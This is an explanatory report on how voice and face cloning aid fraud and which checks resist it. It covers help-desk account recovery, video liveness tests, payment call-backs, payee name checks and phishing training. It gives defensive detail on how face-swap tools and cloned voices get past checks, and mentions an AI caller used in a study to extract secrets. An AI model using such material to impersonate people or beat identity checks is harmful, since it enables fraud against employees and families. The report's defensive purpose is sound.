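The best-known case with a reported voice clone is the August 2023 attack on Retool, a software company. According to Retool, attackers texted its staff, and one employee logged in to a fake page. Someone then phoned that employee, posing as a member of the IT team in what Retool called a deepfake of the real colleague's voice. The caller knew the office floor plan, co-workers' names and the company's internal processes. The employee grew suspicious but still gave one more login code, which let the attackers add their own device to the employee's account. They then took over the accounts of 27 customers.

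Retool has not published a recording of the call, so the only evidence that the voice was cloned is the company's own account of what an employee heard. The employee had already given up a password and a code before the call. A confident stranger who knew the office floor plan might have got the last code without a cloned voice, as Odido's caller did with jargon.

The nearest case in 2026 is a wave of attacks on hedge funds in August. Claims Journal's *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites unnamed people who said the attack featured vishing, in which criminals use technology to mimic voices. The mention of mimicry may describe these calls or just be the reporters' definition of vishing, which doesn't have to involve it. The investment firm Two Sigma said it had stopped the attempt. Two weeks later, JPMorganChase's *AI is making social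 engineering easier than ever* (2026) linked recent reports of vishing to voice cloning but named no case.

Whittaker, who has covered voice-based hacking for years and heard from the groups, writes that the top voice phishers don't use AI. Criminals may not be truthful about their methods, but the Odido recording supports his claim. So far, the public evidence that voice clones help criminals break into accounts is much weaker than the evidence that criminals can break in without them.

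### Personal questions

Asking for an employee number or a manager's name shows only that the caller knows it. A stranger with the right answers passes in his own voice, so synthetic media make no difference to this check. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, tells help desks to reject requests that rest only on an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name. The ShinyHunters criminals, who were behind many of these attacks, have such details from earlier breaches.

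Security questions about a person's life are hardly better. Joseph Bonneau and colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that an attacker could guess an English-speaking user's favourite food on the first try almost 20% of the time. They also found that 40% of English-speaking American users couldn't recall their own answers when they needed them.

### Recognising a voice

In a small company, the person who resets passwords may know everyone's voice. Recognizing a caller takes no effort, and it was a reasonable check before voice cloning. But listeners in Barrington's study usually accepted a clone as the real speaker. They barely knew the voices, so a longtime colleague might do better. Even so, voice cloning has clearly weakened this check, and a familiar voice alone is not enough to justify resetting an account.

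### Bank voiceprints

Some banks let customers identify themselves by speaking. Software turns the voice into a set of measurements (a voiceprint) and compares it with one stored earlier. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that he had got into his own Lloyds Bank account by phone, using a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs software. He also had to give his date of birth, which criminals can often find. One reporter's success with his own account doesn't show how often the method works, and banks may have improved their systems since.

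The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prohibit using voice comparison to verify identity, and allow fingerprints and faces only alongside a physical device. The guidelines set the rules for US federal online services, and many private organisations follow them too.

A voiceprint system with a low error rate could still accept most cloned voices. NIST requires biometric systems to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 tries, but that limit is for impostors who make no effort to resemble the target. Giving up voiceprints would disadvantage customers who struggle with passwords or small screens. A bank could keep the software to flag callers whose voices don't match, as long as a match doesn't grant access.

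### Video calls and selfies

A video call or selfie lets an agent or a program compare a face with a stored photo or an identity card. Mandiant recommends this as a temporary measure during a wave of attacks. The caller holds a government ID next to their face, and the agent checks that the face matches the ID and the name matches the company's records.

An attacker who can swap faces live needs a photo of the employee and a convincing ID card. In September 2026 Whittaker reported a breach of more than 150 million US and Canadian driver's licence photos, linked to names. A breach like this could provide both the photo and a model for the card.

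A human resources (HR) department used a check of this kind in one alleged case. In *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, accuses three former senior employees of Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary of stealing more than $20 million. In one of the four alleged schemes, they hid an employee's departure in 2020 and collected the person's salary for almost five years. When they recorded the departure, HR staff in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, and the three allegedly recruited someone to play the employee. HR then asked for a video call, during which prosecutors say the impostor used an AI program to appear with the former employee's face.

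The charges are unproven, and prosecutors don't describe how HR reacted to the face, so the case isn't evidence that the swap was convincing. The accused were also insiders who controlled the local records, unlike most outside attackers. HR staff on another continent may never have met the employee, and the managers they were checking on could choose who joined the call. Contacting the former employee through an address the managers hadn't supplied would have been a better test than looking at the face.

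### Asking the caller to move

A liveness check tests whether a camera or microphone is capturing a real person who is present. Older checks looked for someone holding up a photo or wearing a mask. A live face swap gets around them because software feeds the fake video into the call in place of the camera's. NIST requires face recognition at login to detect photos and masks but only recommends measures against a substituted video stream. Firc and colleagues point out that the usual international test standard doesn't cover substituted streams.

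A live face swap copies the attacker's own movements, so researchers have looked for requests that make the software produce visible errors. Govind Mittal and colleagues at New York University tested this in *Gotcha*, using recordings of 47 people and face-swapping tools from 2022, and found that some requests made the fakes visibly worse.

*PITCH* (2024), by the same team, applied the idea to phone calls. It used recordings of 100 people doing things that voice-cloning software handles badly, such as whispering. On a difficult set of clips, listeners identified real and fake voices correctly 72.6% of the time alone and 84.5% of the time with a warning from software. Both projects tested tools that are now old.

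Firc and colleagues published a test against newer tools in October 2026. Six volunteers recorded 108 video sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36 and used one of two free programs, DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, to wear someone else's face in the other 72. In each session, they sat still for two seconds and then received five to nine requests in random order. Software scored every moment for signs of a fake.

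The results are area under the curve (AUC) scores. AUC is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Request | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sit still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
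| Cover part of the face with a hand | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Do two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning the head made both programs easier to detect, while smiling and similar expressions hardly helped. FaceFusion was harder to detect when the face was covered than when the person sat still. This may be because the team had switched on a FaceFusion feature that keeps a hand in front of the swapped face looking natural, but they didn't run the same test with the feature off.

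The evidence for these differences between requests is weak. Only the effect of covering the face against FaceFusion has a margin of error that excludes zero. The table contains eight comparisons with sitting still, and even if none of the requests mattered, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one such result by luck.

The result was firmer when averaged over all the requests, which together raised the AUC for whole sessions from 0.878 to 0.988. A useful check would therefore make several random requests rather than rely on one gesture.

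Fakes took about a second longer than genuine sessions to satisfy the software's requests, which was another clue. The gap was clearest when people had to cover their face, the request that gave the weakest visual evidence against FaceFusion. But part of the delay comes from the attacker's computer, so a faster machine would shorten it, and a genuine user on a poor connection might look like an attacker.

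The complete software system, with pass marks set in advance, accepted two of the 72 fakes (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rate of rejecting genuine people could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and even that range is too narrow because the sessions came from only six people. All six were from the same broad ethnic group and sat in daylight in front of a good webcam. The rejection rate also omits genuine users who couldn't follow the instructions quickly enough, because the researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time.

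If the 11.1% held in practice, a help desk that handled 1,000 genuine resets a month would turn away 111 employees. The help desk would have to offer them another way to recover their accounts, and an attacker who failed the video check could ask for it too.

### A manager's approval

Mandiant also tells help desks to get approval from the employee's known manager, through a separate channel, before a reset. Approval proves that the manager wants the reset to go ahead, but not that the employee requested it, unless the manager has checked.

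Synthetic media may be more dangerous when used on the manager than on the help desk, because the manager knows the employee's voice. An attacker could first call the manager in a clone of that voice, claim to have lost their phone and ask the manager to approve the reset when the help desk calls. The help desk would then reach the real manager, who would approve it in good faith, as Fideuram's deceived chairman did for its finance director.

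Manager approval works better if the manager has to call the employee on a number already on file or see them in person. Under Mandiant's rules, the help desk makes this call itself before any reset. If the employee has lost their phone, its number is likely to be the only one on file, so the call won't reach them. The main drawback for genuine staff is waiting, especially at night or when the manager is on holiday. There seem to be no experiments on how often managers approve resets for impostors.

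### Recovery codes

A recovery code proves that the user has a particular piece of paper or can receive messages at a particular address. NIST distinguishes saved codes, which the user prints or writes down in advance, from issued codes, which the service sends when the user needs one. The service can also send a code to a recovery contact, a trusted person the user has named, who passes it to the user.

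Guessing a recovery code is not a practical attack. A saved code must have at least 64 random bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. An issued code can be as short as six digits, but the service must normally block further guesses after at most 100 failures, so the attacker's chance is no better than one in 10,000.

Checking an issued code doesn't involve a voice or face, but criminals can use a cloned voice to persuade the owner to reveal the code. An Odido employee gave a verification code to a stranger. A recovery contact might be easier to fool, because they know the user's voice and expect to help. Issued codes also depend on the user keeping control of their phone number or email account, and the Clorox intruder allegedly changed the phone numbers on accounts.

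Saved codes are cheap, but people lose them or have them stolen along with their laptop. Codes sent by post are slow, and NIST lets those mailed to addresses in the contiguous United States stay valid for 21 days. The delay is tolerable for someone recovering a pension account, but not for an employee who needs to work that afternoon.

### A second passkey

A passkey is a login credential that is stored on a device and works only with the genuine site. When the user logs in, the site sends a random number, and the device uses a secret key to sign it together with the site's address. The real site rejects any signature made for a fake one. The user never sees the key, so they can't read it out to a caller, however convincing the voice is.

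NIST does not consider typed codes phishing-resistant, because a fake site can relay them to the real one within seconds. Passkeys would have blocked the method used against Odido if the employee had been unable to fall back on a password and code.

A user who registers a second passkey on another device can lose the first and still log in. NIST treats replacing the lost passkey in this case as adding a new one, so no agent has to judge who is asking. NIST also advises services to encourage users to have at least two separate ways to log in. Most of the burden falls on the user, who must own a second device, register it in advance and keep it apart from the first.

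Passkeys that sync between a user's devices through a cloud account are more convenient, but anyone who takes over that account may also get the passkeys, so their security depends partly on the account's recovery process. Retool blamed part of its loss on a similar feature in Google Authenticator, which copied an employee's login codes to a Google account.

According to Google Cloud, callers posing as IT staff tell employees that they must switch to passkeys and send them to fake enrolment pages. These pages steal the employee's existing password and code, so the attack works only while the company still accepts the old login. Companies are therefore most exposed during the changeover, when employees expect a call about it.

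### Appearing in person

When someone comes to an office, an employee can compare the visitor's face with an ID card and a staff photo, and no software can alter the face the employee sees. Mandiant suggests an in-person visit as the alternative when a live video call isn't possible, although the visit is the stronger check.

Criminals can still use a forged card or a look-alike, and some are willing to turn up in person. In June 2026 a Google security team reported attacks on law firms and other companies in which people had entered offices posing as IT workers, according to Claims Journal. But a visit exposes the criminal to cameras and arrest, and a gang abroad can't make hundreds of visits in a day. The same protection requires a long trip for an employee who works from home 300 kilometres from the nearest office. Employers could shorten some trips by letting staff visit any branch, as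 long as someone there has a trustworthy photo of them.

### What the US standard requires

For accounts that need two proofs at login, NIST accepts any of three routes to recovery:

- two recovery codes of different kinds, for example one saved and one sent by text
- one recovery code plus another credential already linked to the account
- a repeat of the identity check made when the user enrolled, if there was one

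The identity check for account recovery must be as strict as the original one. If the service kept a good copy of the person's documents or a biometric sample such as a face image, it may repeat only the step of matching the person to those records. Services may also let an agent handle recovery, but they must analyse the risk and document the decision.

Accounts with the strongest logins, which require a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the hardware, get almost no extra protection during recovery. The recovery rules are the same unless the user originally proved their identity in person at the strictest level. In that case, the service must compare a biometric characteristic with the one it collected at enrolment. For other users, a criminal who could never phish the login might still persuade them to read out a printed code and a texted one in the same phone call.

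NIST also requires the service to notify the user of every recovery at the addresses it has on file. For the strongest accounts, the service must also send a letter. A notice doesn't stop the attacker from getting in, but a user who reads it quickly can report the fraud. Holding the new login for a day before activating it would help more, which NIST's rules allow but don't require.

### The methods compared

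| Method | What it proves | Do synthetic media defeat it? | Evidence | Cost to genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | The caller knows certain facts | Not needed; stolen data is enough | Strong: breaches and tests of guessing | Low, but many forget their answers |
| Recognising a voice | The caller sounds like the user | Yes | Good for short clips; one reported break-in | None |
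| Bank voiceprint | The voice matches a stored one | Yes, at least sometimes | One journalist's test; prohibited by NIST | Low |
| Video call or selfie | The picture matches a photo | Sometimes; random requests help | Small tests; one alleged use against HR staff | Some genuine people fail |
| Manager's approval | The manager wants the reset | Yes, if the manager relies on a voice | No direct tests | Waiting for the manager |
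| Recovery code | The user has the code | Not directly; a caller can ask for it | Odido employee gave up a similar code | Codes get lost |
| Second passkey | The user has a registered device | No | Follows from the design | A second device, set up in advance |
| Appearing in person | A matching person is present | No | Little direct evidence | Travel |

The last two methods are the only ones where a convincing fake voice or face doesn't help an attacker, and an organisation loses that protection if its help desk will skip them for a caller who sounds upset or senior. The people most likely to need an exception are genuine users who lost both devices far from an office. For them, an organisation could reasonably combine several of the weaker methods, such as a video call, confirmation from a manager who has met them that week and a day's delay, and restrict what the recovered account can do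 until they visit an office.

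## Which checks stop a fraudulent payment?

Payments have no equivalent of a passkey, because the employee or customer who sends the money has usually logged in properly and intends to send it. So someone has to verify the request that prompted the payment. This check works to the extent that it relies on something the impostor didn't supply and can't copy. Recognizing a voice on an incoming call fails because the impostor placed the call and can clone the voice. Arup's video meeting also failed as a check because the attackers sent the invitation. The employee's later call to head office exposed the fraud.

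### What a second check adds

Suppose a company uses two checks, and each misses 20% of fraudulent requests. If they are independent, 4% of requests get past both (0.2 × 0.2). In the schemes with a false lawyer, however, the fake chief executive tells the employee which lawyer to consult. Let *d* be the share of attacks in which the attacker controls the second check, which then catches nothing:

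share getting through = 0.2 × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.2]

| Attacks in which the attacker controls the second check (*d*) | Frauds that pass the first check, per 1,000 | Frauds that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 |
| A quarter | 200 | 80 |
| Half | 200 | 120 |
| All | 200 | 200 |

A check that the attacker controls can be worse than no check. Suppose 60% of employees would normally phone head office about a strange request, and that this call always exposes the fraud, so 40% pay. If the attacker's fake lawyer persuades half of those who would have phoned to pay without calling, 70% pay.

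Checks that rely on the same information can also fail together, even if done in good faith. If an employee and a supervisor both take a supplier's phone number from a file that a criminal has altered, both will make the same mistake, however careful they are.

### Calling back on a number already on file

A call-back works because an attacker who fakes the number on an incoming call can't redirect an outgoing one. The call-back number must come from a record that existed before the request, since a number in the suspicious email or invoice may be the attacker's.

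The case for call-backs rests on this reasoning and on case records, not on a trial. The Payment Systems Regulator, the UK body that oversees bank transfers, also recommends them to customers. Its *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* advises hanging up on anyone who claims to be from your bank and asks for money, then calling the bank on its public number or on 159, a short number for reaching it.

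The closest thing to a measured effect comes from a bank whose app automatically shows customers whether the bank is on the phone to them at that moment. A caller can't alter what the app shows. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, the bank said that reports of bank impersonation scams had fallen by more than 70% since it introduced the feature in 2024.

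Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Across the UK, cases in which criminals posed as police or bank staff fell by 43% between 2023 and 2025, from 10,594 to 6,016, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). If the bank would otherwise have followed the national trend, it had about half as many cases as expected. But the bank also introduced new fraud-detection rules, which may explain some of the difference, and a bank with a disappointing result would have had less reason to report it.

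Call-backs can fail in several ways:

- A criminal may have taken over the real person's phone number by getting the phone company to move it to another SIM card. This seems to be rare. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, about one for every 25 of business email compromise.
- The person who answers may have been deceived too, as Fideuram's chairman was.
- Nobody may answer, and the employee may pay anyway.

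In family-emergency scams, the caller often has an explanation for why the grandson's own phone won't work. The grandparent can still call his parents or flatmate, who may know where he is.

A call-back that takes ten minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour costs £5. The average CEO fraud in the UK took about £28,000 in 2025, so stopping one would cover the cost of 5,600 calls.

### Approval by a second person

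Many companies require two people to release a large payment. This rule makes theft by an employee harder, because a thief needs an accomplice. It helps against an impostor only if the approver learns something that the first employee didn't pass on. An approver who reads the invoice, sees a colleague's note that the chief executive has confirmed it, and clicks "approve" has checked only what the impostor supplied.

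Companies can make the approval more independent by having the approver make the call-back. They can also let the payment software choose the approver, so that someone impersonating the chief executive can't suggest one. This advice, too, rests on reasoning and cases like Fideuram's. The FBI and UK Finance don't break down losses by whether the victim required a second approval, so their figures don't measure how much the rule helps.

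The household version of this check, in which the second person works at the bank, is better documented. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police if they suspect that a criminal is directing a customer. UK Finance credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million of fraud in 2025 from 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. This total probably assumes that every customer would otherwise have paid. The cashier is a good check because the criminal didn't choose them and can't easily coach them. But only 1% of the payments that UK victims made to fraudsters in 2025 went through a branch, while 79% went through a mobile app.

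Dual approval is harder to carry out than a call-back in a small firm, where the only other person with authority may be on holiday. It also becomes less useful over time, because someone who has released hundreds of genuine payments in a row has little reason to look closely at the next.

### Matching the payee's name

Before a transfer, the sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank whether the name the sender typed matches the name on the account. The UK calls this Confirmation of Payee. The regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to adopt it in 2019, and it now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. Customers trigger over two million checks a day. Payment firms across the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

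Whether checking the name on an account stops a fraud depends on who supplied the name. In an invoice scam, a criminal posing as a company's usual builder sends new account details. The company already knows the builder's name, so a mismatch reveals that the account belongs to someone else. In a secret-acquisition scam, the impostor supplies both the account number and the name of an unfamiliar company that supposedly owns it, so the two match and the check gives false reassurance.

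UK case numbers fit this distinction loosely. Invoice and mandate scams, which name checks should hinder, fell every year from 4,721 cases in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays a dishonest seller, more than doubled over the same period, from 84,292 to 175,809. Name checks should be less effective against these, because the buyer often does not independently know the seller's name. But purchase scams also grew for other reasons, including the expansion of online marketplaces, so they are a poor control group.

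In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator found "some evidence" that Confirmation of Payee checks had slowed the rise in some scams and reduced the stolen money reaching banks that offered them. Fraud was rising at firms without the check, which was one reason the regulator extended it to about 400 more firms. Criminals may have moved their accounts to firms that lacked the check, in which case comparing firms with and without it would overstate how much fraud it prevented overall.

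Reported benefits elsewhere don't separate fraud from typing errors. In a Latvian survey from February 2026, 68% of people had noticed the new check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Latvijas Banka, the central bank, runs one of the services, and its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* rightly counts this as a practical benefit. But someone who mistyped an account number would give the same answer as someone who nearly paid a criminal.

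People also ignore mismatches. In a survey of about 2,000 people three years after the UK introduced the check, 8% admitted they would go ahead without further checks after being told the details weren't an exact match, according to Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*. The share would probably be higher during a scam, when an impostor on the line can explain the mismatch by saying the account is in the lawyers' name.

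False alarms give people a reason to ignore the result of a payee check. *Verification of Payee*, from the French bank Natixis, reports that about 80% of 180 million French transactions in the first month produced a full or partial match. Almost all of the remaining 36 million or so must have been genuine payments with a nickname, a trading name or a failed lookup. Natixis saw little effect on the number of transfers, so the check doesn't seem to have put many people off paying. But the number would also have held steady if people were clicking past the alerts.

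Transfers abroad are the biggest gap in these checks for large frauds. The gang in the $129 million indictment allegedly used accounts in the US, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars. A British or European name check wouldn't cover most of those countries.

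### Limits and delays on new payees

A bank or employer can cap the first payment to a new account or hold it for a day. A cap reduces the loss from each successful fraud. With a limit of £10,000 a day, a criminal would need three days to steal the £28,000 lost in an average UK CEO fraud, and the victim could discover the fraud during that time.

Holding a payment gives the victim, a colleague or the bank time to make a check that the caller had pressured them to skip. This achieves little if nobody uses the time. The Arup employee took about a week to contact head office, so a one-day hold would not have been enough by itself.

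The best evidence on holds comes from the UK, where banks have had a strong reason to use them since 7 October 2024, when they became responsible for refunding most consumers tricked into sending money within the country. The sending and receiving banks split the cost of each refund, up to £85,000 per claim. Eight of the 23 payment firms that Frontier Economics studied said they had introduced holds or pauses for risky payments. Six of those eight had not belonged to an earlier voluntary refund scheme, so the new rule raised their potential refund costs the most.

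Frontier Economics estimated that the value of these scams fell by 21% after the change, or about £73 million a year. It compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, adjusted for a summer peak, and counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance's totals rose in 2025 partly because it counts claims by the date the bank closed them, which can be long after the scam. Counting scams by the date the money moved is better for judging a new policy.

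The estimate can't show how much of the fall came from holds. A law giving banks more time to hold suspicious payments took effect on 30 October 2024, and the final deadline for firms to adopt name checks was the next day. All three changes came within a month, alongside better detection software and more staff.

Frontier Economics also found that fraud fell most at the firms that had the most of it before the refund rule, and takes this as a sign that the rule worked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm with an unusually bad nine months will tend to improve afterwards even if it does nothing.

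The results apply mainly to households. The refund rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it gave banks no new reason to protect a company the size of Arup. UK Finance notes that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

Criminals have adapted to the controls. Some firms told Frontier Economics that fraudsters now have victims send several smaller payments to avoid the checks on large ones. The average number of payments per claim reached 2 in July 2025, compared with 1.7 over the longer run. The refund rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, and consumers' losses on those rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Nobody knows how much of that increase came from criminals switching to transfers abroad, but if all of it did, it would cancel about half of the £73 million improvement.

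Holds mostly affect genuine customers, because fraud is rare. In the year after the rule took effect, about 90 of every million Faster Payments went to scammers. The table compares two hypothetical systems, assuming each catches half of those 90 and staff spend ten minutes on every held payment.

| Payments held, per million | Scam payments stopped | Genuine payments held | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
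| 10,000 (1%) | 45 | 9,955 | 1,667 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 45 | 955 | 167 |

The average scam payment was £749, so 45 of them come to about £34,000. The broader system would save about £20 for each hour of staff time, and the narrower one about £200. This is why banks try to hold only risky payments, such as a first large transfer to a new account. Frontier Economics couldn't measure the real burden of these holds because the firms gave it no comparable figures on how many genuine payments they had delayed. One firm pointed out that a hold on a business account can stop the company from paying its staff.

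Even a well-timed hold may not persuade the victim. Firms described cases that needed several conversations, some lasting hours, and some customers still insisted on paying. One large bank spent £3.6 million on extra staff for this work and now detects 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payment completes, up from about 37% in 2021.

### Code words and personal questions

A family or small team can agree in person on a secret code word, and anyone who gets an alarming call can then ask for it. An impostor with a cloned voice can't give the word without having learned it. A question about a shared memory works the same way and needs no planning, as the Ferrari executive's question about a book showed. The advice is based on reasoning and a handful of such cases, and nobody who recommends it can say how often impostors or real relatives fail the test.

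Genuine callers will sometimes fail, just as people forget the answers to their own security questions. A frightened teenager may not remember a word his family chose two years ago. Suppose that a real grandson would remember it 80% of the time and an impostor would guess it 2% of the time. If the grandmother starts out thinking that the call is equally likely to be real or fake, then

chance he is real after a right answer = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02) = 98%

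chance he is real after a wrong answer = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.98) = 17%

The right code word is good evidence that the caller is the relative he claims to be. If the word is wrong, the person called should hang up and ring the relative or his parents, because he may still need help. An impostor will try to avoid answering, perhaps by sobbing or saying that the police are about to take the phone, and this should be treated as a wrong answer.

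A code word stops being secret once someone says it to the wrong person. An attacker could first phone the grandson in a clone of his mother's voice and ask him to remind her of it. The person who receives a call should ask for the word and never say it. A word shared by 200 employees will eventually leak, so code words suit a family or a finance team better than a whole company. Many answers to personal questions are on social media, so it is better to ask what the family ate last Sunday than to ask for the dog's name.

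### Why impostors ask for secrecy and speed

All these checks need time or another person, and attackers usually try to remove both. Calling the deal secret keeps the employee from mentioning the transfer to a colleague who might find it odd, which was allegedly the purpose of the fake lawyer's script in the $129 million case. A one-hour deadline leaves no time for a call-back. Secrecy and urgency are probably meant mainly to prevent checks, since an urgent secret payment is stranger than an ordinary one.

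A company can require payment checks on everyone's requests, including the chief executive's. An exemption for top executives might cover only 5% of genuine payment requests, but it would also cover every fraud in which the impostor poses as one of those executives. Payment software can enforce the rule by blocking any payment without a logged call-back.

Employees also need to know that nobody will punish them for a delay. Suppose that holding up a genuine urgent payment for a day costs the company £500, and paying a fraudulent one costs £28,000. Delay is then worthwhile if more than about one such request in 57 is fraudulent:

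500 / (28,000 + 500) = 1.75%

Employees have less reason than the company to want a payment request checked. A junior accountant who keeps the real chief executive waiting may suffer for it that afternoon, while the fraud is only a possibility. A written promise from the chief executive that staff may always stop to check would bring their interests closer to the company's.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because real takeovers are confidential, sometimes by law. A company could name one or two people in its legal department who know about every deal, and allow staff to ask them about any request, however secret. If the person requesting a payment forbids this check, the employee has a good reason to refuse. Like most advice for finance departments, these rules are based on known frauds. A company could use simulated calls to test whether its staff follow them under pressure.

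### Freezing money that has already left

If the checks fail, the bank that received the money may still be able to freeze it. In the US, the FBI has had a team for this since 2018. When a victim files a complaint with the transfer details, the team asks the receiving bank to hold the money. If the criminals have already moved it, the team tries the next bank. For transfers abroad, it works through the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police.

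| Cases in 2025 | Number | Amount at stake | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,900 | $1,163.9 million | $679.0 million | 58% |
| Victims aged 60 or over | 642 | $65.4 million | $32.9 million | 50% |
| Critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks | 655 | $261.5 million | $146.6 million | 56% |

The 58% covers only cases in which the team tried to freeze the money, about 0.4% of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received. The amount frozen equals 3.3% of all reported losses. Even if all 3,900 cases had been business email compromise, the team would have acted on at most 16% of such complaints, and a growing number of the cases involved tech-support scams and hijacked accounts instead. The team probably acts mostly when the victim reports quickly and the sum is large, and those cases also have the best chance of success. Frozen money may not have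 been returned to the victim.

British figures cover a wider range of cases and are much lower. According to Frontier Economics, receiving banks returned 16% of the money stolen in claims since October 2024, and returned something in 28% of cases. Victims of CEO fraud got back 20% of their losses in 2025, including any refunds from their own bank. Victims of criminals posing as police or bank staff got back 80%, mostly because of the refund rules rather than recovery of the stolen money.

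About $172 million of the American total came from 326 transfers abroad, an average of $527,000, so money sent overseas isn't always lost. The FBI urges people to contact their bank immediately and ask it to recall the transfer, but it doesn't publish success rates by hours since the transfer. In an August 2025 case, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after criminals posing as their lawyers emailed them. Their bank and their real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success, but all the money was still there when the FBI team asked for a freeze.

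A freeze can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from an older house buyer in Missouri. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and criminals had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money.

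## Do training, warnings and deepfake detectors help?

A call-back works even if the employee is convinced the boss has just phoned. Many organisations also pay for defences that work only if a person or program notices the deception. Ordinary phishing training has little effect on what people do. Alerts during a call look more promising, but researchers have tested them only on people with nothing at stake. Deepfake detectors do well on the best laboratory tests, but most of their alarms would be false if they screened every call.

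### Phishing training at work

Most of the evidence on training concerns email. Employers commonly send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, over eight months in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent everyone one fake email a month. Employees who clicked saw a different kind of training page in each of four groups, and only an error message in the fifth.

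Trained employees clicked on fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the vacation email. If training cuts the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, a criminal who writes to 20 employees still has an 82% chance of getting at least one click, compared with 88% before.

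More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better afterwards.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course had no measurable effect either. Staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

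An earlier trial found that training could do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,773 employees of one company, who received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them saw an optional training page whenever they fell for an email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. Of the people who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, so some may have trusted the company to protect them. The trial did not test compulsory training.

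Lain (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, argues that employees rarely read the material in phishing training exercises, so the benefit comes from the periodic reminder that phishing exists. If that is right, a short reminder could replace most of the lesson.

Some studies report larger benefits. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, although the researchers acknowledge that their design did not rule out every other explanation. The fall could also mean that the later emails were easier to spot. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and others on 355 university members. Mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a message before acting, worked better than extra training in rules. This may suit phone calls too, since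 pausing is useful whatever the caller sounds like.

### Training against phone calls and clones

Training can work against a phone attack, but the effect may not last. In Bullée's experiment, callers persuaded 46% of unwarned employees to run an unknown program, compared with 9% of those warned a week earlier and 55% of those warned two weeks earlier. The two warned groups had only about 11 people each, so their rates are imprecise, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that a yearly course would not help much.

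Even a recent warning doesn't protect everyone. A third of the volunteers who got the strongest warning from Figueiredo and colleagues still gave the secret to the AI caller ViKing. Employees warned months earlier would probably do worse.

Training people to recognise cloned voices has worked even less well. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024), undergraduates learned to listen for features of speech that experts use to recognise fakes. The accuracy of a control group, which got only a short reading about audio deepfakes, improved by 4%, more than the trained group's did. Training made some students more confident without making them more accurate.

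Advice about audible flaws also goes out of date because developers keep removing the flaws. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), early synthetic voices had a robotic tone, unnatural rhythm or breaks between sounds, and newer systems sound closer to human speech. The survey describes the gains from teaching people specific cues as modest. Someone who learned in 2021 that clones sound robotic might now take a smooth, breathy voice as proof that the caller is genuine, which would leave them worse off than a colleague who had never had the lesson. Advice to phone back on a known number avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

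### Training and reporting

Defenders of training can reply that clicks are the wrong measure, because an employee who reports an attack may protect hundreds of colleagues even if a few have fallen for it.

Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Reports came quickly and did not decline over the 15 months. About 10% of the reports of each fake email arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate from these rates that a phishing email sent to 100 employees would lead to 8 to 25 reports. In the last five months, staff reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

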